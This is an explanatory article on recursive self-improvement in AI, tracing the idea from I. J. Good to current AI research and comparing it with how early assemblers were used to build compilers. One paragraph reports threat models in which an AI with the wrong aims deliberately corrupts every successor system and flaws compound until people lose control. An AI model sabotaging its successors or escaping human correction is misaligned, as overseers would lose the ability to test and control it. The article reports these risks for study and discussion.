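# Recursive self-improvement: AI systems that design better AI, and the comparison with building compilers from assemblers

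## What recursive self-improvement means and where the idea came from

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system helps make a better successor, which is then better at making further improvements. One cycle, from an existing system to a working successor, is a generation. Over many generations, the process could in principle lead from systems that people know how to design to systems that no person could have designed. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) wrote that the idea seemed abstract and futuristic until recently, but is plausible now that AI systems can program, do mathematics, use tools and work coherently for long periods.

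Programmers have used simple tools to build better ones before. The first programmers wrote programs as numeric codes. They then wrote assemblers, which translate short names for machine instructions into those codes, and used assemblers to write the first compilers, which translate a higher-level language into machine instructions. They used those compilers to write better ones, so no one ever had to write a modern compiler in numeric codes. One argument for recursive self-improvement, based on this precedent, is that people don't need to be able to design a superhuman system themselves, because a weaker system can help them design a stronger one.

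### How developers make an AI system

A language model is a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, that together turn a stretch of text into a prediction of what comes next. Engineers choose the network's design, collect a very large body of text and code, and run a training algorithm that sets the weights, adjusting them a little at a time to improve the predictions. This stage is called pretraining. In later stages, the model learns through reinforcement learning: it attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The developers then freeze the weights and test the result. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, observes that the later stages have begun to match or overtake pretraining in computing power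 used.

The inputs to AI development are data, algorithms, human labour and compute, which is the computing power used for training, experiments and running the finished model. A better algorithm can achieve the same result with less compute. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, report that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Gains from better algorithms, data and training methods, with compute held fixed, are called software progress. AI systems can help most directly with this kind of progress.

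An AI can already do many of the steps. It can write training code and look for faults in it. It can prepare practice tasks, and automated checkers can score large numbers of attempts. Given a goal and a measure of success, it can run an experiment, look at the result and try again. It is weaker at deciding which experiments deserve the compute. Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports large remaining gaps in the choice of goals, even though Claude, Anthropic's own AI, wrote more than 80% of the code that the company was merging by May 2026. Genewein and colleagues also point out that even superhumanly fast digital researchers would have to wait for large experiments to finish and for factories to make better chips.

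At present, "AI designing AI" mostly means that one model writes code, tasks and tests that people use to train the next. Models also influence their successors indirectly. Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, notes that developers increasingly write public code with AI agents, and that AI companies select some of that code to train later models.

### From Good's remark to seed AI

The idea is about as old as the programmable electronic computer. I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked alongside Alan Turing, stated a version of it in a 1951 review of Douglas Hartree's *Calculating Instruments and Machines*. Good wrote that a machine would probably go from being a man's intellectual inferior to his superior "if the machine could do its own programming". By 1959 he had stated the idea in its modern form, that a good enough machine "can be put to work designing an even better machine"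 (quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Muehlhauser's 2012 timeline of early arguments about dangerous AI). Good thought the result might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

I. J. Good's best-known statement of the idea came in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep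 it under control".

Later authors often drop Good's condition. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, for example, ends the quotation just before it. An article in Gizmodo points out this omission and another, the opening sentence of Good's paper, which said that human survival depended on building the machine early, so he was not simply issuing a warning. He also thought, wrongly, that someone would more likely than not build the machine within the twentieth century. His prediction that it would probably contain "vast artificial neural circuitry" has held up better.

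In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years and argued that it would create still more intelligent entities "on a still-shorter time scale". He reasoned by analogy with evolution. Natural selection tests a change by letting animals live or die, whereas people can try out possibilities in their heads, thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such trials faster still would open a comparable gap between themselves and people. The analogy gives a reason to expect self-improvement to be fast once it starts, but much less reason to think that each entity can design a better one.

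The phrase "recursive self-improvement" came later. Cunningham and colleagues were not certain where it originated, but they credit Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and its risks, with popularizing it from 2001 and plausibly with coining it. In a November 1999 mailing-list message, Yudkowsky had already claimed a related term, "seed AI", for an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite it.

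Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, then distinguished between weak and strong self-improvement, as many later definitions do. He called human culture a weakly self-improving process. Its growth has accelerated because knowledge makes further knowledge easier to acquire, but the brains that acquire it have stayed roughly the same. In a strongly self-improving process, the improver also gets better. Yudkowsky did not expect this to happen early in an AI's development. At first the AI would make only small, mechanical optimisations, as a compiler does. Later it might take over a good part of the work while the programmers still supplied nearly all the creativity. He thought an unintelligent program could not be relied on to bootstrap itself into intelligence.

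### Learning, self-editing, assistance and succession

Researchers use "self-improvement" to mean very different things. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey that sorts 1,250 recent papers, attributes part of the confusion to the field's terms "self-refining", "self-rewarding" and "self-evolving". It helps to distinguish four cases.

A program can learn without changing how it learns. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself and training on the games. As it got stronger, it produced better games to train on, which improved its play further. But people had fixed the network's design and the learning procedure, and neither changed during training.

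A program can also edit its own code without getting better at anything. Yampolskiy's example is a computer virus that rewrites its code so that detection software will not recognise it, but keeps the same underlying algorithm.

AI can also speed up human researchers. At Anthropic, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and little else. In about two hours, Claude traced the fault to a single debugging setting and confirmed a fix. Anthropic's staff still decided what to train and why.

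No AI has yet built its successor without human help, so this example is hypothetical. A company gives a model a compute budget and tells it to produce a better model. The model chooses the design, generates the data, runs the experiments, trains the new model, tests it and decides that it is ready. The new model then receives the next budget. There is no sharp line between assisting with this work and doing all of it. Anthropic describes a progression from chatbots that supplied snippets of code, through agents that edit whole files, to today's agents that run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. The final stage is "closing the loop", and Anthropic leaves its date blank.

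### What the "self" is

Genewein and colleagues say they use the "self" in "recursive self-improvement" in a purely structural sense, to mean that AI contributes to the research that produces AI. The process need not involve a single program modifying itself. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) counts both an AI that improves its own files and an AI that builds an entirely new system. The second is closer to present practice, where developers may train a new model from scratch without reusing the old one's weights.

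In 2015, Yampolskiy asked what "self" refers to if each generation of a self-improving system replaces most of the source code. He set the question aside and described such a system as trying to create a different system that is better at achieving the same goals. Salvaggio (2026), a critic of the idea, raises the same question in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* and regards the whole concept as speculative.

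One reply is to define the self-improving system more broadly. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) treats self-improvement as a property of a whole research system, including people and AI, rather than of an isolated autonomous agent. Sunehag likewise includes human researchers, AI agents and, where relevant, the outside firms that prepare training tasks. On this view, the self-improving system can be an AI company, with its models as parts. Yampolskiy, however, called improvement by humans and AI together "indirect" and doubted that it deserved the word "self" while the human scientists did not change.

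The improvements need not be changes to code. Genewein and colleagues list better designs, better data produced by earlier systems, and better division of labour among many AI agents. They count AlphaZero as an example of improvement through data, though a stricter definition would exclude it because its learning procedure never changed.

### Competing definitions

Definitions of recursive self-improvement differ in what they require of a system. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) sets a low bar, requiring only that an AI system take part in modifying itself, keep the changes, and use the revised system for further work and further improvement. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also requires, much as Yudkowsky does, that the mechanism making the revisions be revised itself and that the new version guide later rounds. In its essay,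 Anthropic reserves the term for a system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and adds that "we are not there yet".

However, an AI might make a successor with no human help that is no better than its maker at making the next one. Under Sunehag's test, a successor shows what he calls positive recursive gain if it needs less work than its maker to make an improvement of a given size, or if it can make a larger improvement with the same work and information, provided that the maker really contributed to producing the successor. Suppose that a system needs 100 units of work to make a 10% improvement. Its successor passes if it can make a further 10% improvement with 90 units. If the successor needs 110, it is still a better system than its maker, but improvement has become harder.

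Sunehag's test measures each improvement from the system that makes it, because a stronger system starts closer to any fixed target and would otherwise pass too easily. The gain must also recur along a whole sequence of successors. If work comes in whole steps and the first system needs *w*₀ of them to make an improvement of fixed size, that number can fall at most *w*₀ − 1 times. A longer sequence must at some point deliver larger improvements or use more outside information.

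An AI company could fail this test and still speed up. More computers and contributors can make up for the growing effort each advance takes, and AI agents can cut the human hours per improvement while total machine work goes up. So faster releases are weak evidence that the loop has closed in Sunehag's sense.

Cunningham and colleagues found the existing uses of the term so inconsistent that they built their economic models around other concepts. Self-sustaining acceleration is progress that keeps speeding up through AI's own contribution, with no growth in human labour or compute. They define an intelligence explosion strictly, as growth to infinity in finite time, while most other writers use the phrase for any very rapid rise in capability. For example, if capability first doubles in twelve months and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings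 fit into two years, which is an explosion in the strict sense. If the doubling time instead shrinks from twelve months towards six but never goes below six, progress keeps accelerating without an explosion.

Cunningham and colleagues dispute Good's "unquestionably". They argue that progress could slow even if a machine designed all its successors, because each new idea might be harder to find than the last, or some other input, such as compute, might run short. Whether recursive self-improvement has begun thus depends a good deal on the definition. It has begun under the permissive definition but not under Anthropic's, and under Sunehag's nobody can tell without measuring the work that went into comparable improvements.

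### The danger, and what the argument needs

People worry that recursive self-improvement could lead to catastrophe, both because it could happen quickly and because each system could pass its flaws on to the next. If AI systems improve faster than people can test and correct them, people may face systems far beyond their control before they have learned to control weaker ones. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* adds that a single AI with the wrong aims could deliberately corrupt every system after it, and that a lead of a few months over a rival could become permanent. Anthropic describes a less deliberate version, in which rare flaws in today's models compound with each generation until people lose control, though it also says that well-behaved models might find safety methods that people have missed. Vinge listed human extinction among the possible outcomes. In an Associated Press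 report that Fortune carried in September 2026, a physics professor called full autonomy "the worst idea in the history of humanity". Conitzer is more cautious about the forecast than about the stakes, and argues that researchers do not yet have clear frameworks even for thinking about the likely outcomes.

All of this assumes that the loop works. Good moves quickly from one better machine to an intelligence explosion, in an argument that the philosopher David Chalmers later analysed in *The Singularity*. Whether the first leads to the second depends on three questions. Can an AI system, with or without human help, make a successor more capable than itself? Can that successor do the same, and so on? Do the gains grow or shrink with each generation?

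## Can a maker build something more capable than itself?

The claim that people don't need to be able to design a superhuman AI themselves rests on three premises:

1. People can build an AI system that is somewhat useful for AI research.
2. Such a system can help build a better one, which is also more useful for AI research.
3. The better system can help in the same way, and so can enough of its successors to reach superhuman ability.

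If all three premises hold, people only have to design the first system. The first premise is already true, since Claude wrote most of the code that Anthropic was merging by May 2026. The third depends on whether gains grow or shrink from one generation to the next. The oldest objections are to the second premise, and they start from the idea that makers cannot put more into a product than they have themselves. Most of these objections would apply to human makers too, so a single machine that outdoes its builder is evidence against them.

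People often confuse the claim that a maker can be less capable than its product with the claim that a maker can fail to understand its product. An electronic calculator multiplies faster than its designers, yet they can explain every circuit in it. Two parents can raise a child who becomes a far better mathematician than either of them, without knowing how the child's brain does mathematics. The argument for recursive self-improvement needs only the claim about capability. But if makers also don't need to understand what they build, building a better successor becomes much easier, and keeping control of it becomes harder.

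### Lovelace's objection and Turing's reply

In the 1840s, Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished, had no pretensions "to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". If that is true of all computers, a machine could design a better AI only if people already knew how to tell it to, in which case they would hardly need the machine.

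Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, gave several replies to Lovelace. He agreed with Douglas Hartree that she had no evidence of machines that learn. He also argued that the Analytical Engine was a universal computer. With enough storage and speed, it could imitate any other digital machine, so if any digital machine can originate something, the Engine could too.

Turing also said that machines often surprised him, though he did not expect this to silence critics. He argued that people who think machines cannot surprise anyone wrongly assume that a mind that knows a fact knows all its consequences at once. Someone can know the rules of chess without knowing the best move, and a programmer can know exactly how to make a machine search for an answer without knowing what it will find.

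Turing then compared minds to an atomic pile, an early kind of nuclear reactor. In a small pile, a neutron from outside causes a disturbance that dies away. In a large enough pile, the disturbance grows. Turing thought most human minds are "subcritical", because an idea put into them produces on average less than one idea in reply, while a few turn one idea into a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could be made supercritical. He called the comparison a recitation "tending to produce belief", not an argument.

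Turing proposed building a machine that learns. He estimated that about sixty people working at his own pace might write by hand, in fifty years, a program that could pass for a person in typed conversation, if they threw nothing away. He thought it would be quicker to write a simple "child machine" and educate it. The teacher would then be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", so Turing found it strange to say that such a machine could do only what people knew how to order it to do. He also thought it possible that machines would soon help to write their own programs.

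Modern AI developers work much as Turing proposed, training a model instead of choosing its weights by hand. Lovelace's remark is still true of the training algorithm, which does what its programmers ordered, but her remark is of very little use for predicting what the trained model can do.

### Whether a maker must understand its product

Another objection, attributed to the IBM research engineer Emerson Pugh, is that if the human brain were simple enough for us to understand, we would be too simple to understand it. Yampolskiy similarly points out that a squirrel cannot work out how a squirrel's brain operates, and he adds that a system may find it harder to understand itself as it improves.

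The writer Ted Chiang defended Pugh's saying in *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter* (2021) with the example of the roundworm *C. elegans*. The worm has 959 cells, not counting reproductive cells, and 302 of them are neurons. Biologists have sequenced its genome, traced the cell divisions that produce each cell and mapped every connection between its neurons, but they still do not completely understand its behaviour. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 285 million times as many. Chiang suspects that we will need most of them to understand the worm, and that understanding ourselves will be harder still.

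The example is good evidence that understanding a brain is hard, even with a complete wiring diagram. It matters for AI design only if designers have to understand what they improve. Chiang considers the reply that they don't, and says it assumes hidden "intelligence knobs", settings that raise a system's intelligence when turned. He saw few good candidates. He also points out that people with an IQ of 160 have never found a way to raise someone else's from 70 to 100, which ought to be easier than building a superhuman mind.

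But people can't copy a brain, change a billion connections, test the result and restore the old version if it is worse. AI developers can do all of this with a network's weights. They can also adjust quantities that come close to Chiang's knobs, such as the network's size, the amount of training data and the compute. Increasing these has made models much more capable, even though developers only partly understand what the weights do. So a maker could produce something better even if Pugh's saying is true.

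### Whether machines can only make simpler machines

A lathe is more complicated than the screws it cuts, and a factory is more complicated than its cars. It is natural to conclude from such cases that a maker is always more complicated than its product. Yampolskiy turns this idea into an argument by contradiction. Suppose that a program cannot solve some problem, then rewrites itself and solves it. The rewriting was part of the program's own activity, so the program could solve the problem all along, which contradicts the initial assumption. Informally, an agent that can produce a more intelligent agent would already be as capable as the new one.

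The argument that a maker can't build something more capable than itself switches between two senses of "can". In the first, a maker can do anything it could eventually bring about, including by building something else to do it. In the second, it can do only what it is able to do now, in the time available. In *Complexity and Intelligence*, Yudkowsky compares the argument to saying that Einstein's mother must have been a great physicist. The second sense is the one that matters in practice, and in that sense a maker can build something more capable than itself without contradiction.

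The mathematician John von Neumann described a critical size below which the making of machines by machines is "degenerative" and above which it can become "explosive", because each machine can produce others that are "more complex and of higher potentialities than itself". Yampolskiy quotes this passage from work published in 1966, after von Neumann's death.

Von Neumann's design for a self-reproducing machine shows how a machine could build something more capable than itself. One part, the constructor, builds any machine from a written description. A copier duplicates the description without interpreting it. A controller runs the constructor and the copier in turn and puts the copied description inside the new machine. If the description is of the machine itself, the machine reproduces. If the description also includes an arm that the machine lacks, the offspring will have the arm. The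 offspring also gets a copy of the description, so its own offspring will have the arm too. A lathe can't do this because it has no general constructor and no description to copy.

The design shows that complexity does not have to fall, but it does not explain where the description of a useful new part comes from. Somebody has to write it, or it has to arise by chance and something has to pick it out from the useless ones.

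### Closed programs and Kolmogorov complexity

A more careful version of the same objection uses a mathematical measure of complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity, or algorithmic complexity, of an object is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A million repetitions of "01" have low complexity because a very short program can print them, while a million random digits usually have high complexity because no program much shorter than the list of digits can print them.

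*Is there a model for RSI?* (Mahoney, 2008), a message to a mailing list, gives as its first argument against recursive self-improvement (RSI) that a machine cannot output a machine of greater algorithmic complexity. Taken literally, this is wrong. In the same discussion, Peter de Blanc imagined a machine that copies itself and adds one to a model number stored in each copy. The copies form an infinite series of different machines, but only finitely many machines are no more complex than the original, so some machine in the series must output a machine more complex than itself.

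The increase is tiny, though, as Mahoney later calculated. In his model, as Yampolskiy reports it, a program has a numerical goal, and each program in a series writes the next, which does better at that goal. The complexity of the *n*th program then grows at most in proportion to the logarithm of *n*. This is because the *n*th program can be specified with only the first program, the number *n*, and a fixed instruction to run each program and take the one it writes, until *n* is reached. The first program and the instruction stay the same length as the series goes on, so only *n* grows, and writing *n* in binary takes about log₂ *n* digits. After a million generations, the series has gained about 20 bits, roughly the information in four random letters of the alphabet. Yampolskiy takes this to imply that self-improvement would yield very little knowledge in practice.

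The theorem is sound, but a limit on complexity does not imply a limit on capability. Yudkowsky imagines a program that simulates the evolution of 10⁴⁴ organisms, lets them compete and prints out the winner. The winner might be a remarkable organism, but its Kolmogorov complexity is no greater than the program's, because the program specifies it completely. A few million random changes to the organism would greatly increase its complexity and presumably kill it. McCabe (2008), replying to de Blanc, observed that a billion PCs are probably not vastly more complex than one PC, although they can do far more.

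Kolmogorov complexity also doesn't measure how long a program has to run. The discussion *contra anton on kolmogorov complexity and recursive self* includes the example of AlphaZero after one game of self-play and after 10²⁰ games. The two have almost the same complexity because their code differs only in the number of games to play, but they would be very different to anyone who wants to play Go today. A successor can be better because its maker has already done a long computation and stored the result.

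More time does not always help. Chiang imagines an AI as good as an average programmer, running a hundred times faster for a year. It would have the equivalent of a century to write code, but he sees no guarantee that it would make the research breakthrough needed for a smarter AI. This is a fair objection to treating speed as a substitute for ability, but it does not make the logarithmic bound a limit on ability.

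The other gap in the inference is that Mahoney's model deliberately excludes outside information. In *A model of RSI* (2008), a later exchange on the same mailing list, he said that by recursive self-improvement he meant a process that does not use "external information not available at the start". He did not count machine learning, human education or evolution. AI companies collect new data, run experiments and learn from users, so the bound does not apply to what they do.

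The restriction does matter for a program that receives no information from outside. If someone tosses a coin and hides it, the program can't determine which side came up, however much it improves itself. It can work out more of what follows from its existing knowledge, which may be a great deal, but other facts about the world have to come from observation.

### Amplifying selection

In a 1952 paper, W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in machines and animals), asked whether a mechanical chess player could outplay its designer. He argued that it could if the designer let it use information from its own experience. The finished player's design would then come partly from the person who built it and partly from its environment.

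Ashby developed the idea further in *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier* (1956). He thought people were wrong to admire geniuses for producing new ideas, since any random process will eventually produce all of them. By his calculation, the molecules in a cubic centimetre of air, turning left or right as they collide, spell out the equation cos²*x* + sin²*x* = 1 in binary code more than a hundred thousand times a second. They spell out false equations just as readily. A child who learns mathematics produces fewer equations than before, because the child has become selective.

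Ashby used the example of a stoker to answer the objection that, if intelligence is mostly selection, a machine selects only what its designer built it to select. Medieval engineers knew that a man cannot get more work out of a machine than he puts in, yet a stoker can keep a whole factory running by shovelling coal into the furnace, because the coal supplies most of the energy. Selection can also work in two stages. Suppose you know two plumbers, Brown and Green, and decide to ring Green. Choosing between the two is one bit of selection. Your secretary then finds Green's number among 50,000 in the directory, which is 15.6 bits, so the secretary does most of the selecting.

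Ashby had built a machine on this principle, the Homeostat. It had four needles and four boxes of electrical components that acted on one another. Whenever the needles were not stable at the centre, the machine changed the conditions inside the boxes until they settled, drawing on about 300,000 combinations that Ashby had taken from a table of random numbers. Ashby specified the result he wanted, and the machine found a combination that produced it.

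Trying every possible design would take too long, so whether a search succeeds depends much less on the machine's speed than on whether it can recognise a partly correct answer. Suppose a design has a thousand components, each with a hundred possible settings. There are 100¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, too many for any computer to try, even at a million combinations every microsecond. But if the components can be tested one at a time, the search needs only 100,000 trials, which take a little over a day at one trial a second.

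### Checking is often easier than finding

A search also needs a reliable test, and it helps that checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Turing gives the example of finding a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. Someone who tries each number in turn from 51 reaches the answer, 81, on the thirty-first attempt, but can check it with two short calculations: 8 + 1 = 9 and 9² = 81. The difference in effort can be far greater with large numbers. A computer can multiply two primes of several hundred digits almost instantly, but recovering them from the product may be beyond any existing machine.

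In some AI research, checking a result is easier than producing it. Inventing a training algorithm that reaches the same score with half the compute may take great ingenuity, but a much less ingenious researcher, or a program, can test it by running it. A weak judge can therefore pick out good work by a more capable researcher, or lucky finds from blind trial and error.

Mahoney disagreed. Another of his arguments against self-improvement was that an agent able to reliably test a more intelligent agent would already be that smart, and he noted that nobody knows how to test for an IQ above 200. The claim about testing isn't true in general, because a mediocre chess player can identify a better one by losing to it repeatedly. But general intelligence is much harder to score than a game. Yampolskiy asks how a system should compare one version of itself that is better at chess with another that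 is better at poker. He also cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no single procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it has a property such as high intelligence. Developers don't need such a procedure because they only have to test a few candidates, but they do need to know that a good score reflects the ability they mean to measure.

Premise 2 is therefore strongest where results are easy to measure, such as the speed of a program or the correctness of a proof. It is weaker for choosing which research to pursue, and weaker still for judging whether a successor will behave well in untested situations.

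Natural selection is the extreme case of a maker without understanding. It has no plan and no theory of brains, yet it produced people by keeping the variants that survive and reproduce. Turing compared this process to the development of his child machine. The machine's structure corresponds to heredity, changes to it correspond to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement corresponds to natural selection. He hoped that this would be faster than evolution, since an experimenter who can trace a weakness to its cause can often think of a change that will fix it. There is certainly room to improve on evolution's speed, given how many organisms it has gone through. The 10⁴⁴ organisms in Yudkowsky's example are one estimate of how many have ever lived on Earth.

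### Samuel's draughts program

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, produced an early and well-documented case of a program that outplayed its author. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), he reported that a computer could take only eight or ten hours of playing time to learn to play better checkers than the person who had written its program. Scientific American's *To Beat a Computer at Chess, Prevent It from Learning* (1950) had already suggested that a chess machine "might well defeat the program designer", who could respond by weakening its play.

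Samuel built a good deal into the program, including the rules and a method of looking ahead, usually three moves at first and further when captures were pending. At the end of each line of play, the program scored the position by adding up numerical features of the board, which Samuel called terms, each multiplied by a weight. It then worked backwards to its best move, assuming the opponent would also choose well. Samuel wrote a list of 38 candidate terms. He also fixed one term himself, the advantage in pieces, because it defined the program's goal. If he had reversed that term's sign, the program would have learned to get better at giving its pieces away.

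The program learned the rest of the scoring formula by choosing which 16 of the 38 terms to use at any time, whether each should count for or against a position, and how much weight to give it. Samuel did not know the right choices, and he deliberately withheld standard openings and other expert advice.

The program improved by comparing its direct score for a position with a score it obtained a move later by looking ahead. Looking ahead usually gives a better estimate, so a difference between the scores suggested that some of the weights were wrong, and the program adjusted them. It also replaced terms that repeatedly proved to be of little use with others from the list. To test the changes, the learning player, Alpha, played against Beta, which kept its formula fixed during each game. If Alpha won, Beta adopted Alpha's formula. After Alpha failed three times, the program set Alpha's most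 important weight to zero, because Alpha was probably stuck.

Alpha played extremely badly for the first seven games. Between the fifteenth and twenty-first, some fairly good amateurs found it "tricky but beatable", and by the twenty-eighth it was approaching the level of a better-than-average player. Progress was erratic, partly because an opponent's bad moves caused the program to change good weights. In a second series, after Samuel corrected this and other faults, Alpha won 18 of its first 28 games against Beta, drew six and lost four.

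Samuel also noticed a loophole. The program adjusted its scoring formula to make its early scores agree with its later ones. A useless formula, such as one that counted the squares on the board, would have made them agree perfectly, because the number of squares never changes. Only the fixed term for pieces prevented this, so the program's success depended on a small piece of human judgement about what to measure.

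After 28 games, Samuel's checkers program still had not learned how to win with two kings against one in a double corner. Samuel wanted the program to invent its own terms for evaluating positions but found no satisfactory way to make it do so. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, he reported that it had greatly improved but still could not outplay the masters. AlphaZero later surpassed every human player without a list of terms from its programmers.

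These programs show that a maker can build something more capable than itself, at least at a task with a clear test, without knowing in advance what the product will learn. This refutes the general objection to premise 2 but doesn't establish premise 3. Samuel's program played draughts better than Samuel did, but it couldn't write a draughts program, so the series ended after one step.

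## How compilers were built from assemblers

A program that translates other programs makes its own replacement easier to write, unlike Samuel's checkers program. Starting in 1949, programmers used this to move from writing strings of binary digits to writing in languages that look like algebra. They came to call the method bootstrapping, which means using a simple tool to build a better one, then using the better tool to build the next or to rebuild itself.

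### Machine code and the first assembler

A computer's processor carries out one instruction after another, and each instruction is a number. A program written as these numbers is called machine code. EDSAC, a computer that Maurice Wilkes and his team built at the University of Cambridge, stored each instruction as 17 binary digits, or bits. The first five bits gave the operation, such as adding a number to the one in a register called the accumulator. The next bit was unused, the following ten gave a memory address, and the last showed whether the number at that address was short or long.

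In June 1949, Wilkes wrote a program to print a table of squares, which Richards reproduces in *EDSAC Initial Orders and Squares Program*. Three of its instructions add 1 to the number in location 76, after an earlier instruction has set the accumulator to zero:

| Machine code | Written form | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 11100 0 0001001100 0 | A76S | Add the number in location 76 to the accumulator |
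| 11100 0 0000000100 0 | A4S | Add the number in location 4, which this program uses as its 1 |
| 00111 0 0001001100 0 | U76S | Copy the total back into location 76 |

Anyone writing the left-hand column by hand has to remember that 11100 means "add" and convert every address into binary. The whole program takes up 92 locations, so the programmer has to get 1,564 digits right. The middle column is much easier to write because it uses a letter for each operation and ordinary decimal addresses. It is an early form of assembly language, which an assembler translates into machine code.

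EDSAC's first assembler consisted of 31 instructions called the initial orders, which David Wheeler wrote in May 1949. The machine had no earlier assembler to load them, so the engineers wired their bits into uniselectors, rotating switches of the kind used in telephone exchanges. When an operator started EDSAC, the switches copied the initial orders into the first 31 memory locations, and the machine ran them.

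The initial orders read a program from punched paper tape, one character at a time. Suppose the tape contained A76S. EDSAC's code for the letter A was 11100, the same five bits as the operation "add", so the assembler only had to move them to the front of the instruction. The address started at zero. For each digit, the assembler multiplied the address by ten and added the digit, so 7 followed by 6 gave 7 × 10 + 6 = 76. The S marked the end and set the last bit to 0. The assembler then added the pieces together, stored the result in the next free location and started on the next instruction. To save space, Wheeler made one of the 31 instructions also serve as the number ten in the multiplication. The entire assembler was 527 bits, or about 66 bytes.

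In *The EDSAC Order Code*, Wheeler recalled trying to make the letters that stood for instructions easy to remember. Programmers still had to work out where everything would go in memory. A second version of the initial orders, which the University of Cambridge Computer Laboratory dates to August 1949, could adjust the addresses in a subroutine (a ready-made piece of program for a common job) to fit wherever the programmer put it. Wheeler explained in *Programme Organisation and Initial Orders for the EDSAC* (1950) that this let the laboratory keep a library of subroutines and made long programs easier to construct.

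The assembler did not prevent mistakes in the programs themselves. EDSAC printed its first table of squares on 6 May 1949, in 2 minutes and 35 seconds. The next day, according to Renwick's *The start of the EDSAC log* (transcribed in 1997), the team attempted a table of primes and found the "programme incorrect".

Once programmers have an assembler, they can use it to write a better one, or rewrite the first in its own notation. Richards prints the initial orders in the same letters and decimal numbers that they translate. In principle, the initial orders could have translated this listing into their own bits, although no tape of it ever existed. Unix, an operating system that Ken Thompson and colleagues wrote at Bell Labs, reached a similar point around 1969. Dennis Ritchie's *The Development of the C Language* recounts that once Unix had its own assembler on a small computer called the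 PDP-7, programmers could write and test new programs on the same machine without paper tape.

### From subroutine libraries to FORTRAN

An assembler usually turns each line into one instruction. A compiler translates a higher-level language, in which a single line can stand for many instructions. In FORTRAN, for example, the line N = N + 1 does the same job as the three EDSAC instructions above.

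The word "compiler" first meant only a program that put other programs together from a library of subroutines. Grace Hopper, a mathematician at Remington Rand, developed one called A-0 in 1951 and 1952. *The Education of a Computer* (Hopper, 1952) showed how this kind of "compiling routine" could work. To calculate *y* = e^(−*x*²) sin *cx*, a mathematician would split the formula into steps, such as squaring *x* and multiplying *x* by *c*. Each step got a short code, such as "amc" for multiplication by a constant, and numbers identifying its inputs and results. The compiling routine looked up the right subroutines, adjusted their addresses and copied them into a program.

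Hopper thought a well-stocked library would cut programming from weeks to hours. A finished program could go into the library as a more advanced subroutine, so each job could make later ones easier. She described a second type of compiling routine that worked on formulas. It would take a function, derive the formulas for its derivatives, and pass them to the first type, which would produce the program to calculate them.

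John Backus, who led the FORTRAN project at IBM, wrote in *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III* (1981) that in early 1954 A-2, a successor to A-0, was largely a "subroutine-fixer". Most systems that made programming easier also slowed the computer down by a factor of five or ten, and programmers had concluded that efficient programming could not be automated. But programming and debugging could account for three-quarters of the cost of running a computer, which was a strong economic reason to try.

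Backus proposed FORTRAN to his manager in late 1953. His team wrote the compiler in assembly language for the IBM 704. For more than two years, they expected to finish in about another six months, but they didn't finish until April 1957. *The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System* (Backus, Beeber and colleagues, 1957) puts the total effort at 18 person-years.

Backus and colleagues also gave an example of the time the compiler could save. After a one-day course and some time with the manual, a programmer wrote a program of 47 FORTRAN statements in four hours. The 704 compiled them into about 1,000 instructions in six minutes. The first results were wrong, so he found his mistake, corrected one statement and recompiled the program. He estimated that writing the instructions by hand might have taken him three days, plus the time to debug them. Backus and colleagues chose the example themselves and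 warned that one case is a poor measure of a system's usefulness, but the saving is large enough to show why people wanted compilers.

The compiler also made programs more efficient. If a formula used B/2 twice, the compiler produced code that calculated it only once. It moved calculations out of loops to avoid repeating them unnecessarily, and it rearranged expressions to make them faster. Backus recalled that the team was often astonished by changes that "we would not have thought to make as programmers ourselves". Whoever had written the relevant part of the compiler could still work out what it had done.

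### Compilers in their own language

A compiler written in assembly language can be hard to change. Robert Brayton began the first compiler for Lisp, a language that AI researchers used, in 1957 and had it working by 1960. Blair reports in *Structure of Lisp Compiler* that it became difficult to maintain after Brayton left the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Meanwhile, Klim Maling wrote a Lisp compiler in Lisp, but the project apparently dropped it because of the argument that a compiler written in assembly language would be faster. *The Compiler in LISP* (1959), an unsigned memo, argues for using Lisp because it made the major changes expected in the compiler easier.

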